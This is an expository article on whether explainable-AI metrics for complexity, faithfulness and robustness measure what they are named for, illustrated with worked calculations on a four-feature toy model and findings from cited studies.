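# Do explanation metrics measure what they are named after? Complexity, faithfulness and robustness scores in explainable AI

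## How a quality of explanations becomes a number

Explainable AI research studies why a machine learning model gave a particular output. Most of these models are neural networks with millions of learned parameters, and a doctor or a loan officer would learn nothing from reading them. Researchers have therefore written explainers, which are procedures that take a model and an input and return something a person can read. The most common kind of explanation is an attribution, which gives each input feature a number for how much it counted in the model's output for that one input. The features might be income, age and past defaults in a loan application. For a photograph, they are the pixels, and software usually shows the attribution as a heat map over the picture.

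People use attributions as evidence. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives two examples: a clinician who wants to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and a developer looking for the spurious feature behind a wrong prediction. If the attribution misdescribes the model, the clinician relies on the wrong grounds and the developer fixes the wrong thing. Researchers therefore score explanations with formulas given names like "faithfulness", "complexity" and "robustness". Whether such a formula measures the quality it is named after is a separate question, which is easier to examine with a model small enough to work through by hand.

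### Four explanations of one small model

Consider a model with four features that fits on one line:

f = 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃x₄

At the input (1, 1, 1, 1), the output is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. Most explainers also need a baseline value, which replaces a feature to "remove" it. Here the baseline value is 0 for every feature. With every feature removed, the output is 0, so an attribution has 4 units of output to account for.

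Explanation A consists of Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way of dividing the payoff of a cooperative game among its players. Start from the baseline and switch the features to their actual values one at a time, noting how much the output rises at each switch. Then average each feature's rise over all the possible orders of switching. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the formula as

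φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of features, S is a set of features, and v(S) is the output with only those features switched on. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i.

In the small model, x₁ adds 2 whenever it is switched on, and x₂ adds 1. Because of the product x₃x₄, switching on x₃ adds 1 if x₄ is already on and nothing otherwise. Since x₄ comes before x₃ in half of the 24 orders, x₃ gets 0.5, and by the same reasoning so does x₄. The formula gives the same value, since the sets that contain x₄ have weights of 1/12, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/4, which add up to 1/2. So A is (2, 1, 0.5, 0.5), which sums to 4.

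Shapley proved that only one rule for dividing a total among players meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never changes the result gets zero, and when games are combined, their shares combine in the same way. An exact calculation needs the model's output for every possible set of features, which Sarpong and Commey consider practical only up to about 20 features. Beyond that, software estimates the shares by sampling.

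Explanation B is gradient times input. The gradient for a feature is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. The rate is 2 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. For x₃ it equals the current value of x₄, which is 1, and for x₄ it equals the value of x₃, also 1. Multiplying each rate by the feature's value gives (2, 1, 1, 1). B takes far less computation than A, but its numbers sum to 5, one more than the output, because the product of x₃ and x₄ is counted in full for both features.

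B's numbers still have a valid interpretation. In this model, each one is exactly how much the output falls when that feature alone is removed. Removing x₃ alone lowers the output from 4 to 3, and so does removing x₄ alone. A instead divides the whole output among the features.

Explanations C and D are fixed answers, given for every input and every model without any calculation. C is (1, 0, 0, 0). It ranks the most important feature first by luck, but assigns nothing to the other three, which together produce half of the output. At the input (0, 1, 1, 1), where x₁ contributes nothing, C still assigns all the credit to x₁. D is (1, 1, 1, 1), which hides that removing x₁ lowers the output twice as much as removing any other feature.

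| Explanation | Where it comes from | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Shapley values | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| B | Gradient times input | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| C | Fixed answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | Fixed answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

D sums to 4, like A. This is also luck (at (2, 1, 1, 1) the output is 6 and D still sums to 4), but it shows that formal checks can mislead. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) points out that an explainer that gives every pixel an equal share can satisfy several proposed axioms. Its explanation is useless, even though the shares add up, change smoothly with the input, and are the same for any two models that compute the same function.

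### Why there is no answer key

Nobody knows the right attribution for the models that people want to understand. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) note in *Unifying VXAI*, their review of evaluation methods, that knowing this ground truth would require knowing the model's internal reasoning. Anyone who knew that would have little need for the explainer. Tomsett and colleagues tried to create ground truth by generating images from rules. They succeeded only with very simple models, and their results did not match those from more complex models and datasets.

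Full knowledge of the model would not settle everything either, since A and B disagree about x₃ and x₄ even though the formula for f is known. Sarpong and Commey work through a similar case, the product x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). From a baseline of (0, 0), Shapley values give each feature one half, and so does Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input. If the baseline is (1, 0) instead, Integrated Gradients gives everything to x₂, the only feature that still changes. Each answer is correct for its own baseline. A also depends on the baseline, and becomes (2, 1, 0, 1) when the baseline is 1 for x₃ and 0 for the other features.

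The meaning of "important" is also in some doubt. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model may use age to correct the reading. An attribution that credits age then describes the model's calculation correctly, but a doctor who concludes that age is a risk factor is wrong. Haufe and colleagues argue that most uses people have in mind for attributions require knowing whether a feature is itself related to the outcome, which this attribution doesn't show.

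To judge an explanation, many studies have more or less relied on having an expert look at the heat map. Dembinsky and colleagues explain why this fails. If the heat map covers the region an expert would have picked, the model and the explainer may both be sound, or both may be faulty in ways that happen to produce a sensible picture. If the heat map looks odd, the explainer may have failed on a good model, or it may have correctly exposed a bad one. Only one of these four cases leads a person who judges by eye to a correct conclusion. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks, while faithfulness is how accurately it represents what the model does with an input. An explanation can have either without the other. People also tend to trust a prediction more readily when it comes with an explanation, often without examining the explanation closely.

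### From words to a score

Researchers have no correct explanations to compare against, so they describe in words a quality that a good explanation would have, then look for a formula to measure it. The formula and its settings together are an operationalisation of that quality.

*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) borrows a four-level scheme from social scientists, who have spent decades studying things like ideology and democracy that nobody can measure directly. The first level is the background concept, the loose set of meanings people attach to a word. The second is the systematised concept, an explicit definition that selects some of those meanings and ties them to things one can observe. The third is the measurement instrument, the procedure used to measure the concept, and the fourth is the measurements it produces. *Position* argues that machine learning researchers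 often appear to go straight from the background concept to the instrument, which makes it hard to know exactly what the instrument measures. The paper is mainly about tests of generative AI, but explanation metrics have the same problem, and it can arise at several points.

The most obvious step is from words to a formula. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) define complexity as the cognitive effort a user needs to understand an explanation, but concede that the computational definitions all measure size in some form. Larger explanations presumably often take more effort to understand, but a patient may find five familiar symptoms easier to follow than two obscure laboratory values.

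Faithfulness is hard to turn into a number because it is unclear what an explanation asserts. Suppose someone summarizes A as "x₁ and x₂ were what mattered". This could mean that the output would drop sharply without those two features, or that those two features alone would be enough to keep it high. The output of f is 1 without them and 3 with only them. Each reading leads to a different formula, and Shanklin and colleagues show that such formulas can rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

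Inconsistent naming makes this worse. According to Subhash and colleagues, papers use the same term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity. For example, what is called robustness in one paper is called stability or even fidelity in another. In *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026) reviewed eleven surveys of the field and found that researchers often introduce a metric without stating which quality it is meant to measure. They describe the mapping from qualities to metrics as "neither unique nor exact".

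A formula also has settings that someone must choose before it yields a number: the baseline value, how many features to remove at a time, and how much to change the input. These choices can matter a great deal. Removing x₃ from the small model lowers the output by one unit when its baseline value is 0 but doesn't change the output when its baseline value is 1. There is no obvious way to remove a pixel from a colour image. Tomsett and colleagues found that earlier researchers had used several methods, mostly without explaining their choice, and tried two themselves, replacing the pixel with the dataset mean and replacing it with random colours. According to Gipiškis and Kurasova, one of the field's recurring faults is that papers report results without the context in which those results are valid.

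For one of their metrics, testing every pixel in every image would have taken too much computation, so Tomsett and colleagues picked 100 of the 1,024 pixel positions at random and used the same 100 for every image. This is a reasonable shortcut, though a different random 100 might have given a somewhat different score.

The last step is interpreting the score. An average over thousands of images describes the explainer overall, but a person about to act on one prediction needs to know how good that prediction's explanation is. Haufe and colleagues note that a developer can also make an explainer look particularly faithful by choosing the metric that suits it. An explainer may also score well because of a quirk in the formula, so Gipiškis and Kurasova want every new metric to come with a statement of how someone could game it.

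### Reliability and validity, or how to measure a person's height

Measurement theory divides these problems into two kinds. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) explains the difference using the example of a person's height.

A nurse who measures the same adult's height on ten mornings will get slightly different readings, because the ruler tilts a little or the nurse misreads a mark. Jacobs and Wallach write each reading as ĥₙ = h + εₙ, the true height plus an error. If the errors scatter evenly around zero, the average of many readings approaches the true height. Reliability is the consistency of the readings, so large scatter means low reliability. Wearing shoes on only some mornings also lowers reliability, because the readings may jump by an inch or more.

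Suppose the patient wears the shoes every morning. The readings agree, but they are all too high, and averaging them would not help. This is a failure of validity, the degree to which a procedure measures what it is supposed to measure. Heights on dating websites have the same problem. Jacobs and Wallach cite research that found both men and women overstate their height there, men more often and by more. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, links random error to reliability and systematic error to validity. A metric can therefore be reliable without being valid. Tomsett and colleagues stress that reliability is still necessary for validity, so it is worth testing even where validity cannot be established.

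Validity also depends on the purpose of the measurement. Shoes count towards height for someone designing a workspace, and seated height may be more relevant for a person who uses a wheelchair. Jacobs and Wallach insist that validity is a matter of degree and that people have to argue for it rather than settle it with a checklist.

Height is easy to measure because everyone roughly agrees on what it is and can see it. Qualities like faithfulness are harder to define and can't be seen directly, much like a patient's need for care. Jacobs and Wallach discuss models that American healthcare providers use to choose patients for extra support, many of which use the cost of a patient's care to represent need. But among equally sick patients, those with less access to care cost less. When Obermeyer and colleagues examined one such model, only 18% of the patients it selected were Black, although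 Black patients in the United States are on average in worse health. A model like this can predict costs accurately and still miss patients who need support, because cost is a poor measure of need.

Without ground truth, one way to detect such a failure in an explanation metric is to check whether it agrees with other metrics for the same quality. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement can give a false sense of security when nobody has validated the other metrics. In their example, two scores for the risk that a defendant will reoffend both use arrests as a stand-in for crimes. The scores will probably agree, but neither will account for crimes that led to no arrest. Two faithfulness metrics could likewise agree just because they remove pixels in the same unnatural way.

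Another approach is to test a faithfulness formula on clear cases. C and D are poor explanations of f on any reasonable reading, so if the formula ranks either of them above A, the formula or its settings are probably at fault. This test doesn't require proving that A is the one right explanation of f, or that A is better than B, which may be impossible.

### Three criteria and several hundred metrics

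Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020) wanted to help practitioners choose among the growing number of explainers. In *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, they ask for low sensitivity, high faithfulness and low complexity, the qualities that researchers most often try to measure. Their reasons come largely from the philosophy of science.

An explanation has low sensitivity, which others call robustness, if it changes little when the input changes slightly. Bhatt and colleagues start from the philosopher Peter Lipton's view that an explanation should vary in proportion to changes in the thing it explains. They infer that small changes to the input should leave the explanation nearly unchanged, especially if the output stays the same. The inference needs that last condition because, on Lipton's view, an abrupt change in the model's behaviour should change the explanation abruptly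 too. Bhatt and colleagues allow for this by comparing only nearby inputs that have the same output. Subhash and colleagues offer a more practical reason for wanting low sensitivity: users tend to assume that an explanation for one input also holds for similar ones, and may act on that assumption.

The philosophical argument for faithfulness is that an explanation should capture what is relevant, and Bhatt and colleagues want attributions to correspond to the features that are important to the model's output. The stronger argument is that people who misunderstand how a model reached its output can make bad decisions as a result.

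Bhatt and colleagues favour low complexity, meaning explanations that use few features, because people cannot process much information at once. They cite the philosophers Batterman and Rice in support of minimal explanations containing only relevant and representative features. This argument only justifies leaving out irrelevant features, so it does not support an explanation like C, which is short because it leaves out x₂, x₃ and x₄, all of which affect the output.

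Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 relevant publications and more than 360 individual metrics, whereas earlier reviews had listed between 10 and 90. They merged the metrics into 41 groups, whose members work in similar ways but can differ in their details and settings. They also sorted the metrics under seven qualities. Three of these, parsimony, fidelity and continuity, correspond roughly to the three criteria of Bhatt and colleagues.

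In the small model, C is the same for every input and puts all its attribution on a single feature. No explanation can beat it on sensitivity or complexity as Bhatt and colleagues define them, which leaves faithfulness as the only one of the three criteria that can count against it.

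## Complexity: entropy, sparseness and how hard an explanation is to understand

The simplest way to measure how hard an explanation is to understand is to count its non-zero attributions, as Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020) do in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*. The count is 1 for C and 4 for A, B and D. An attribution of 0.0001 adds as much to the count as one of 100. Nearly every pixel in a photograph has some tiny effect on a neural network's output, so the count for a heat map is often close to the total number of pixels, even when one region clearly stands out.

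Three other formulas avoid this problem. Entropy and the Gini index measure how unevenly an explanation divides its attribution among the features. Effective complexity uses the model to measure how many features a reader needs.

### From attributions to a complexity score

Bhatt and colleagues use entropy. Take the absolute value of each attribution and divide it by the total, so that feature i has a share pᵢ and the shares add up to 1. The complexity is then

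H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

In A, the shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The first two features each add 0.347 to the entropy and the last two each add 0.260, for a total of 1.213. Entropy is 0 when one feature has all the attribution and reaches its maximum, ln d, when all d features have equal shares. That maximum is 1.386 for four features and about 9.6 for an image of 120 by 120 pixels, so it makes sense to compare scores only between inputs of the same size. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives a rough number of features, which is easier to interpret: 3.4 for A, 3.8 for B, 1 for C and 4 for D.

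Economists use the Gini index to describe inequality of income. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, apply it to explanations under the name "sparseness", following Chalasani and colleagues (2020). Rank the features from the smallest attribution (rank 1) to the largest (rank d), and calculate

G = Σ (2rᵢ − d − 1) |φᵢ| / (d Σ |φᵢ|)

where rᵢ is the rank of feature i and φᵢ is its attribution. With four features, the ranks have weights of −3, −1, 1 and 3. For A this gives −1.5 − 0.5 + 1 + 6 = 5, and dividing by 4 × 4 gives 0.3125. A high Gini index means a concentrated attribution, so here a high score counts as simple. The highest possible score with four features is 0.75.

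Effective complexity, also from Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, is the number of top-ranked features that someone must know to predict the output within a chosen tolerance. The calculation ranks the features by the size of their attributions, holds the top feature at its actual value while varying the others, and averages the resulting error in the output. It then holds one more feature at a time, in rank order, until the average error falls below the tolerance.

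For simplicity, suppose that a feature that "varies" in the small model takes its baseline value of 0, and that the tolerance is 1.5. A ranks x₁ first. Keeping only x₁ gives an output of 2 instead of 4, an error of 2. Adding x₂ reduces the error to 1, so A has an effective complexity of 2. B and C both rank x₁ first and leave the other three features tied, so they score 2 if the software takes x₂ next and 3 if it doesn't. D leaves all four features tied, so it can score anything from 2 to 4.

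| Explanation | Non-zero attributions | Entropy | Gini index | Effective complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1.213 | 0.3125 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 1.332 | 0.15 | 2 or 3 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 2 or 3 |
| D | 4 | 1.386 | 0 | 2, 3 or 4 |

C scores best on the first three metrics, none of which uses f, but loses this advantage under effective complexity. That metric uses only an explanation's ranking of the features, so B and C always tie. Its scores also depend heavily on the tolerance. At 0.5, all four explanations score 4, because leaving out any feature changes the output by at least one unit. At 2.5, A, B and C all score 1, because an explanation that accounts for only half of the output is within tolerance.

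### What the numbers leave out

Entropy and the Gini index depend only on the sizes of the attributions. If A's numbers were rearranged so that x₄ got 2 and x₁ got 0.5, the explanation would be wrong about f but would keep both scores. Scrambling the pixels of a heat map that clearly outlines a dog doesn't change the scores either, although a person would then see only speckle.

The entropy and sparseness scores don't depend on whether readers know what the features are. Both formulas use absolute values, so the scores also don't depend on whether the features all push the output in the same direction or some push against others. Subhash and colleagues call the entropy definition computationally convenient but doubt that it always matches how people think of complexity.

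Sometimes a spread-out attribution is correct. For the model x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ at the input (1, 1, 1, 1), both Shapley values and gradient times input give (1, 1, 1, 1), the same as D. No explanation with four features can have a higher entropy. Bhatt and colleagues accept this and state that an explanation with equal attributions is complex under their definition even if it is faithful. But this explanation is easy to remember, because a reader only needs to know that all four features count equally.

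Entropy can do more harm when researchers use it as a target. Bhatt and colleagues want to merge the results of several explainers into one explanation whose entropy is no higher than that of any of the originals. They show that a plain average can fail this condition. If one explainer gives (−1, 0) and another gives (0, 1), both explanations have an entropy of 0, but their average, (−0.5, 0.5), has the maximum entropy for two features. To meet the condition, the merged explanation must assign all the attribution to one feature and discard what the other explainer found. If both features affect the output, this makes the explanation simpler by omitting a real effect.

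Klotz and colleagues found a similar problem in satellite images. They compared two heat maps of an image labelled "forest", which shows land almost entirely covered by trees. The first came from Occlusion, an explainer that covers one patch of the image at a time and records how much the model's certainty falls. This map highlights the forest evenly and has a Gini index of only 0.08. The second came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network, dividing it among the neurons of each layer until it reaches the pixels. That map concentrates on one small area and has a Gini index of 0.47. Klotz and colleagues consider the first map easy to interpret and the second compact but misleading.

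They are surely right about the first map, which anyone can describe in a few words. The case against the second is weaker, because a model might well recognise a forest from one distinctive patch, and the compact map might then be the more faithful one. Klotz and colleagues themselves say elsewhere that only a small region of such an image may contain the information needed to classify it.

The explainer's settings also affect the score. In this study, Occlusion used a patch 50 pixels wide on images 120 pixels wide, and each pixel's attribution was averaged over all the patches that covered it, so the map could hardly be very concentrated. Occlusion had the lowest average Gini index of the five explainers on all three datasets, probably in part because of the patch size. Klotz and colleagues suggest adjusting complexity metrics for the area that a class covers, which would help with forests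 but would not correct for the patch size.

### Timing people as they read

Timing people while they use an explanation is a more direct way to find out what makes it hard to understand. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) did this in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, using decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules. They wrote the rules by hand to resemble those a machine learning system might produce.

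The rules described the food preferences of imaginary aliens in three of the experiments and their medical treatments in the other three. Participants had no prior knowledge of these aliens, so they had to rely on the rules. A rule might be that a grumpy alien wants dairy or vegetables in rainy weather, and an on-screen dictionary listed which foods counted as dairy. Each participant answered three kinds of question. In simulation questions, they worked out what the system would recommend. In verification questions, they checked a given recommendation against the rules. In counterfactual questions, they decided whether a recommendation would become right or wrong if one fact about the alien changed.

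Lage and colleagues varied the rules in three ways. In the experiments on size, a decision set had 2, 5 or 10 lines, and each rule's outcome had 2 or 5 terms. In the experiments on new concepts, the set contained 1, 3 or 5 conditions that the reader had to work out first. Half of the versions named each condition on a separate line and then used the name, while the others wrote the condition out wherever it applied. The last two experiments varied how often the same conditions reappeared, from 2 to 5 times.

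They recruited 150 people for each of the six experiments through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. After they removed everyone who had failed the practice questions and a few people who had apparently been distracted, each experiment had between 52 and 70 participants left. The table shows regression estimates of how much each change added to the time people took to answer correctly.

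| Change to the rules | Recipes (seconds) | Medicines (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| One more term in each outcome | +1.6 | +2.4 |
| One more new concept | +5.9 | +6.0 |
| Writing concepts out instead of naming them | −7.9 | −13.0 |
| One more repetition of the conditions | +0.9 | +1.9 |

A new concept slowed readers about as much as five or six extra lines. After correction for multiple tests, the effect of new concepts was statistically significant in both domains, the effects of lines and terms in only one, and the effect of repetition in neither. Researchers who design rule-based systems have often tried to reduce repetition, so they may have been working on the kind of complexity that matters least.

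Lage and colleagues expected named concepts to help readers by giving a long condition a short name, but the names slowed people down. This may be because readers had to look in two places, first for the meaning of the name and then for the rule that used it. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reports the same pattern in the group's earlier version of the experiments, which used only verification questions. One named concept in that version was "windy", which applied when the alien was checking the news or coughing. A word that readers already understood might have saved them time, and Lage and colleagues suggest testing whether familiarity matters.

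None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. Participants were told to put accuracy before speed, so difficulty probably showed up as extra time. Counterfactual questions also took roughly 9 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions about comparable rules. How hard an explanation is therefore depends partly on what the reader has to do with it, which a formula applied to the explanation alone can't take into account.

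These explanations were rules rather than attributions, so the figures don't carry over directly. But a line in a decision set is something like a feature with a non-zero attribution, and the number of lines had a fairly modest effect. New concepts had a much larger effect, and none of the four formulas has a term for them. Lage and colleagues mention an old psychology finding consistent with this, that people can hold about seven items in working memory but an item can be a familiar group. The letters CIAFBINSA are hard to remember as nine items but easy as three for anyone who knows the CIA, FBI and NSA.

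### Longer explanations that people prefer

If size were a good measure of difficulty, people should at least tend to favour short explanations. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) tested this with pairs of rules that a computer learned from data. Each pair had a shorter and a longer rule that applied to a similar number of cases. In one pair, the short rule classed a mushroom as edible if it smelled of anise, and the long rule did so if it had broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and a brown spore print. Crowdworkers chose the rule they found more plausible and indicated how strongly they preferred it.

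Fürnkranz and colleagues collected 1,002 judgments on 158 pairs of rules and measured how rule length related to preference with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. Tau was 0.37 for rules about mushrooms and 0.20 for rules about the quality of life in cities, so people leaned towards the longer rules in both domains. It was close to zero for films and traffic accidents. People did not significantly prefer the shorter rules in any of the four domains.

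Some of this preference may have come from a misunderstanding. In everyday English, "friends and colleagues" usually includes friends who aren't colleagues, so people might think that adding conditions with "and" makes a rule cover more cases, when it makes the rule cover fewer. Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the experiment with people who had passed test questions on the logical meaning of "and". The correlation fell to −0.03 for cities but was still 0.28 for mushrooms.

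Finding a rule plausible is different from understanding it, and most earlier studies that measured understanding found that people understood small models better. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, Huysmans and colleagues (2011) found that people using larger models answered more slowly, less accurately and with less confidence. But when Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) asked 100 students which of two models was more comprehensible, the students chose the larger models for data about employment, which they were likely to know something about, and the smaller ones for data about contact lenses. Prior knowledge seems to make a long explanation easier to follow, or at least more appealing.

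Kononenko (1993) found that medical experts rejected the rules from a decision tree because they were too short. The experts preferred a display that gave a weight for every attribute of the patient, sorted into those that supported the diagnosis and those that counted against it. This display is essentially an attribution with no zeros, and most complexity metrics would penalise it. Sorting the weights presumably made them easier to read, but entropy doesn't depend on how they are arranged.

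However, the explanations people prefer aren't always good for them. Lage and colleagues cite a study by Bussone and colleagues (2015) of software that helps clinicians reach a diagnosis. Very detailed explanations increased the clinicians' trust but also led them to rely on the software too much. Short explanations, or none, prevented over-reliance but reduced trust.

### Concentration as a cheap first filter

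Researchers who propose complexity metrics mostly make modest claims for them. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez write that their metrics are "not meant to replace user-studies". They want to use them to pick out a few promising explanations, so that a user study takes less time and money. A rough measure may be good enough for this purpose. An attribution spread over 200 laboratory values will almost certainly take longer to read than one limited to three, whatever the layout.

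The metrics are quick to compute. On one of their datasets, Klotz and colleagues needed 0.06 seconds to calculate either entropy or the Gini index, compared with 3.4 and 13.3 seconds for two faithfulness metrics. The Gini index also separated obviously bad explanations from real ones. Heat maps made of random numbers had average Gini indices between 0.06 and 0.19, while no real explainer averaged below 0.31.

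Among real explainers, though, concentration was a poor indicator of faithfulness. DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activity on the image with its activity on a baseline image, had the highest average Gini index on all three datasets. Occlusion had the lowest on all three, but on two of them it scored best on a faithfulness metric that relates attributions to the drop in the model's certainty when pixels are removed. Klotz and colleagues doubt that metric for images like the forest, where removing a few pixels changes little, so this comparison is only suggestive. Subhash and colleagues report the same mismatch from studies of ordinary photographs. Plain gradient maps look noisy but are relatively faithful, while Guided Backpropagation produces much cleaner pictures that misrepresent the model.

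Preferring the most concentrated explanation is therefore defensible only among explanations that are equally faithful. Effective complexity includes a similar condition, because it counts only features that together are enough to keep the error below the tolerance. Subhash and colleagues also mention a proposal to judge explainers along a curve from the most faithful explanation to the simplest, instead of at one point.

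The condition rules out C but is less helpful for choosing between good explanations. A beats B on both entropy and the Gini index, but both give the reader four numbers to take in, and (2, 1, 0.5, 0.5) is probably not noticeably easier to read than (2, 1, 1, 1).

Klotz and colleagues tested explainers on a dataset of Chinese satellite images. DeepLIFT and GradCAM, which produces coarse, smooth heat maps, both scored 0.75 on the faithfulness metric just mentioned, but the two complexity metrics ranked them in opposite orders. DeepLIFT was simpler by the Gini index (0.70 to 0.57), while GradCAM was simpler by entropy (0.85 to 0.43, on a scale where higher means simpler).

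Such a disagreement can occur even with four features. The attribution (12, 1, 1, 1) has a Gini index of 0.55 and an entropy of 0.720, while (1, 1, 0, 0) has a Gini index of 0.50 and an entropy of 0.693. The first, with one dominant feature and three minor ones, scores better on the Gini index, while the second, with only two equal features, scores better on entropy. A developer choosing between them would need to know whether readers can safely ignore the three small numbers, which depends on what they will use the explanation for.

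## Faithfulness by deletion: removing important features and watching the output fall

C scores well on complexity, so faithfulness metrics have to penalize it. The most common ones are based on the idea that if an attribution picks out the features that matter to the model, removing those features should make the output fall quickly.

### Deletion curves

Bach and colleagues first used this idea, under the name pixel flipping, on images whose pixels are either black or white. They flipped the pixel with the highest attribution to the other colour, recorded the output, and moved on to the next pixel. A pixel in a colour photograph has no opposite colour, so Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, replaced small regions of the photograph with random colours instead. Their score is the area over the perturbation curve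 (AOPC):

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σ [ f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ]

Here x⁽⁰⁾ is the original image, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements, and the sum runs from k = 0 to k = L. An explainer's score is the average over many images, and higher scores are better.

In the small model, A ranks x₁ first and x₂ second, with x₃ and x₄ tied. The output starts at 4 and drops to 2, 1, 0 and 0 as features 1, 2, 3 and 4 are set to zero in turn. The cumulative falls are 0, 2, 3, 4 and 4, so the AOPC is 13/5 = 2.6. No order scores higher. The worst order scores 1.6, and the average over all 24 orders is 2.17.

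*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced two scores, deletion and insertion. Deletion is the area under the curve of the output as pixels are removed, so a low score is good. It equals the original output minus AOPC. In the example above, the five outputs average 1.4, which is 4 minus 2.6. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and adds the pixels back, most important first. A high score is good, because a few important pixels should be enough to raise the output. Inserting features 1, 2, 3 and 4 in turn gives outputs of 0, 2, 3, 3 and 4, an average of 2.4.

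Petsiuk and colleagues wanted scores that don't depend on human opinion, since a network may recognise a car partly by the road beneath it, and a person might wrongly mark down an explanation that highlights the road.

DeYoung and colleagues proposed similar scores for text in *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that supported each answer. These scores test a set of words R, such as the few with the highest attributions:

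Comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

Sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

High comprehensiveness means that the model's output depended on these words, while low sufficiency, confusingly, means that they were enough on their own. The table shows all these scores for the small model, with R as the two highest-ranked features.

| Explanation | AOPC (high is good) | Insertion (high is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
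|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.6 | 2.4 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 2.4 or 2.6 | 2.2 or 2.4 | 3 | 1 or 2 |
| C | 2.4 or 2.6 | 2.2 or 2.4 | 3 | 1 or 2 |
| D | 1.6 to 2.6 | 1.4 to 2.4 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 |

The ranges come from ties, as they did for effective complexity. These scores also use only the order of the features, so B and C get the same scores, although B credits all four features and C credits one. If the software breaks ties by taking the lowest-numbered feature first, even D gets the same scores as A. Breaking ties at random would lower D's average, but B and C would still match. Exact ties are probably rare in real heat maps, but the sizes of the attributions don't affect the scores there either. For example, (2, 1, 0.5, 0.4) and (100, 3, 2, 1) give the same order and therefore the same scores.

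### Features that are enough but not needed

The same explanation can score well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness. Take the model max(x₁, x₂), which outputs the larger of its two features and so gives 1 at the input (1, 1). Keeping only x₁ leaves the output at 1, so an explanation that names x₁ alone has a sufficiency of 0, which is perfect. Removing only x₁ also leaves the output at 1, so the same explanation has a comprehensiveness of 0, which is as bad as this model allows. Both results are correct, since x₁ is enough for the output but not needed for it. Naming both features gives the best result on both scores, but doesn't show that either feature alone is enough.

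The two scores can also rank explanations in opposite orders. If the model is max(x₁, x₂) + 0.5x₃ and every feature is 1, the output is 1.5. An explanation that names x₁ has a sufficiency of 0.5 and a comprehensiveness of 0, while one that names x₃ has a sufficiency of 1 and a comprehensiveness of 0.5. Lower sufficiency and higher comprehensiveness are better, so x₁ is the better explanation by the first score and x₃ by the second. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that choosing between such scores depends on what the explanation claims about the model, so it is not a neutral decision about measurement.

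Redundancy like this is common in satellite images, where one patch of farmland looks much like the next. Klotz and colleagues removed pixels from an image of farmland, starting with those that a GradCAM heat map ranked as most important. The network's certainty that the image showed agricultural land was still 0.98 with 10% of the pixels gone and 0.64 with half gone, and it fell to 0.31 at 90%. When they removed the least important pixels first, certainty was still 0.72 at 90%. The heat map therefore did contain useful information about which pixels mattered, even though the slow decline in the first test would normally suggest a poor one.

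A class that covers a small area loses its evidence much sooner than one that covers a large area. An explainer's average score therefore depends partly on how much of each image the classes cover. Klotz and colleagues recommend removing the least important pixels first, which preserves the evidence for small classes longer and gives more balanced results.

### Outputs that fall because the input is strange

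The formula for f works for any four numbers, so removing a feature only takes away what that feature contributed. But neural networks learn from examples, and a photograph covered in grey squares may be unlike any of them. The output may fall on such an out-of-distribution input even if the squares cover nothing important.

Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, changed the predictions of two widely used kinds of image network by altering randomly chosen pixels in photographs, even though most of the content remained visible. In other examples, removing pixels led to labels such as "jigsaw puzzle", which presumably described the damage rather than the content of the photograph.

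Removing features can also raise the output. When Klotz and colleagues covered part of a field with a black rectangle, the network's confidence that the image showed agricultural land rose from 0.90 to 0.99. In a deletion test, the covered pixels would seem to count against that class, even though they showed part of the field.

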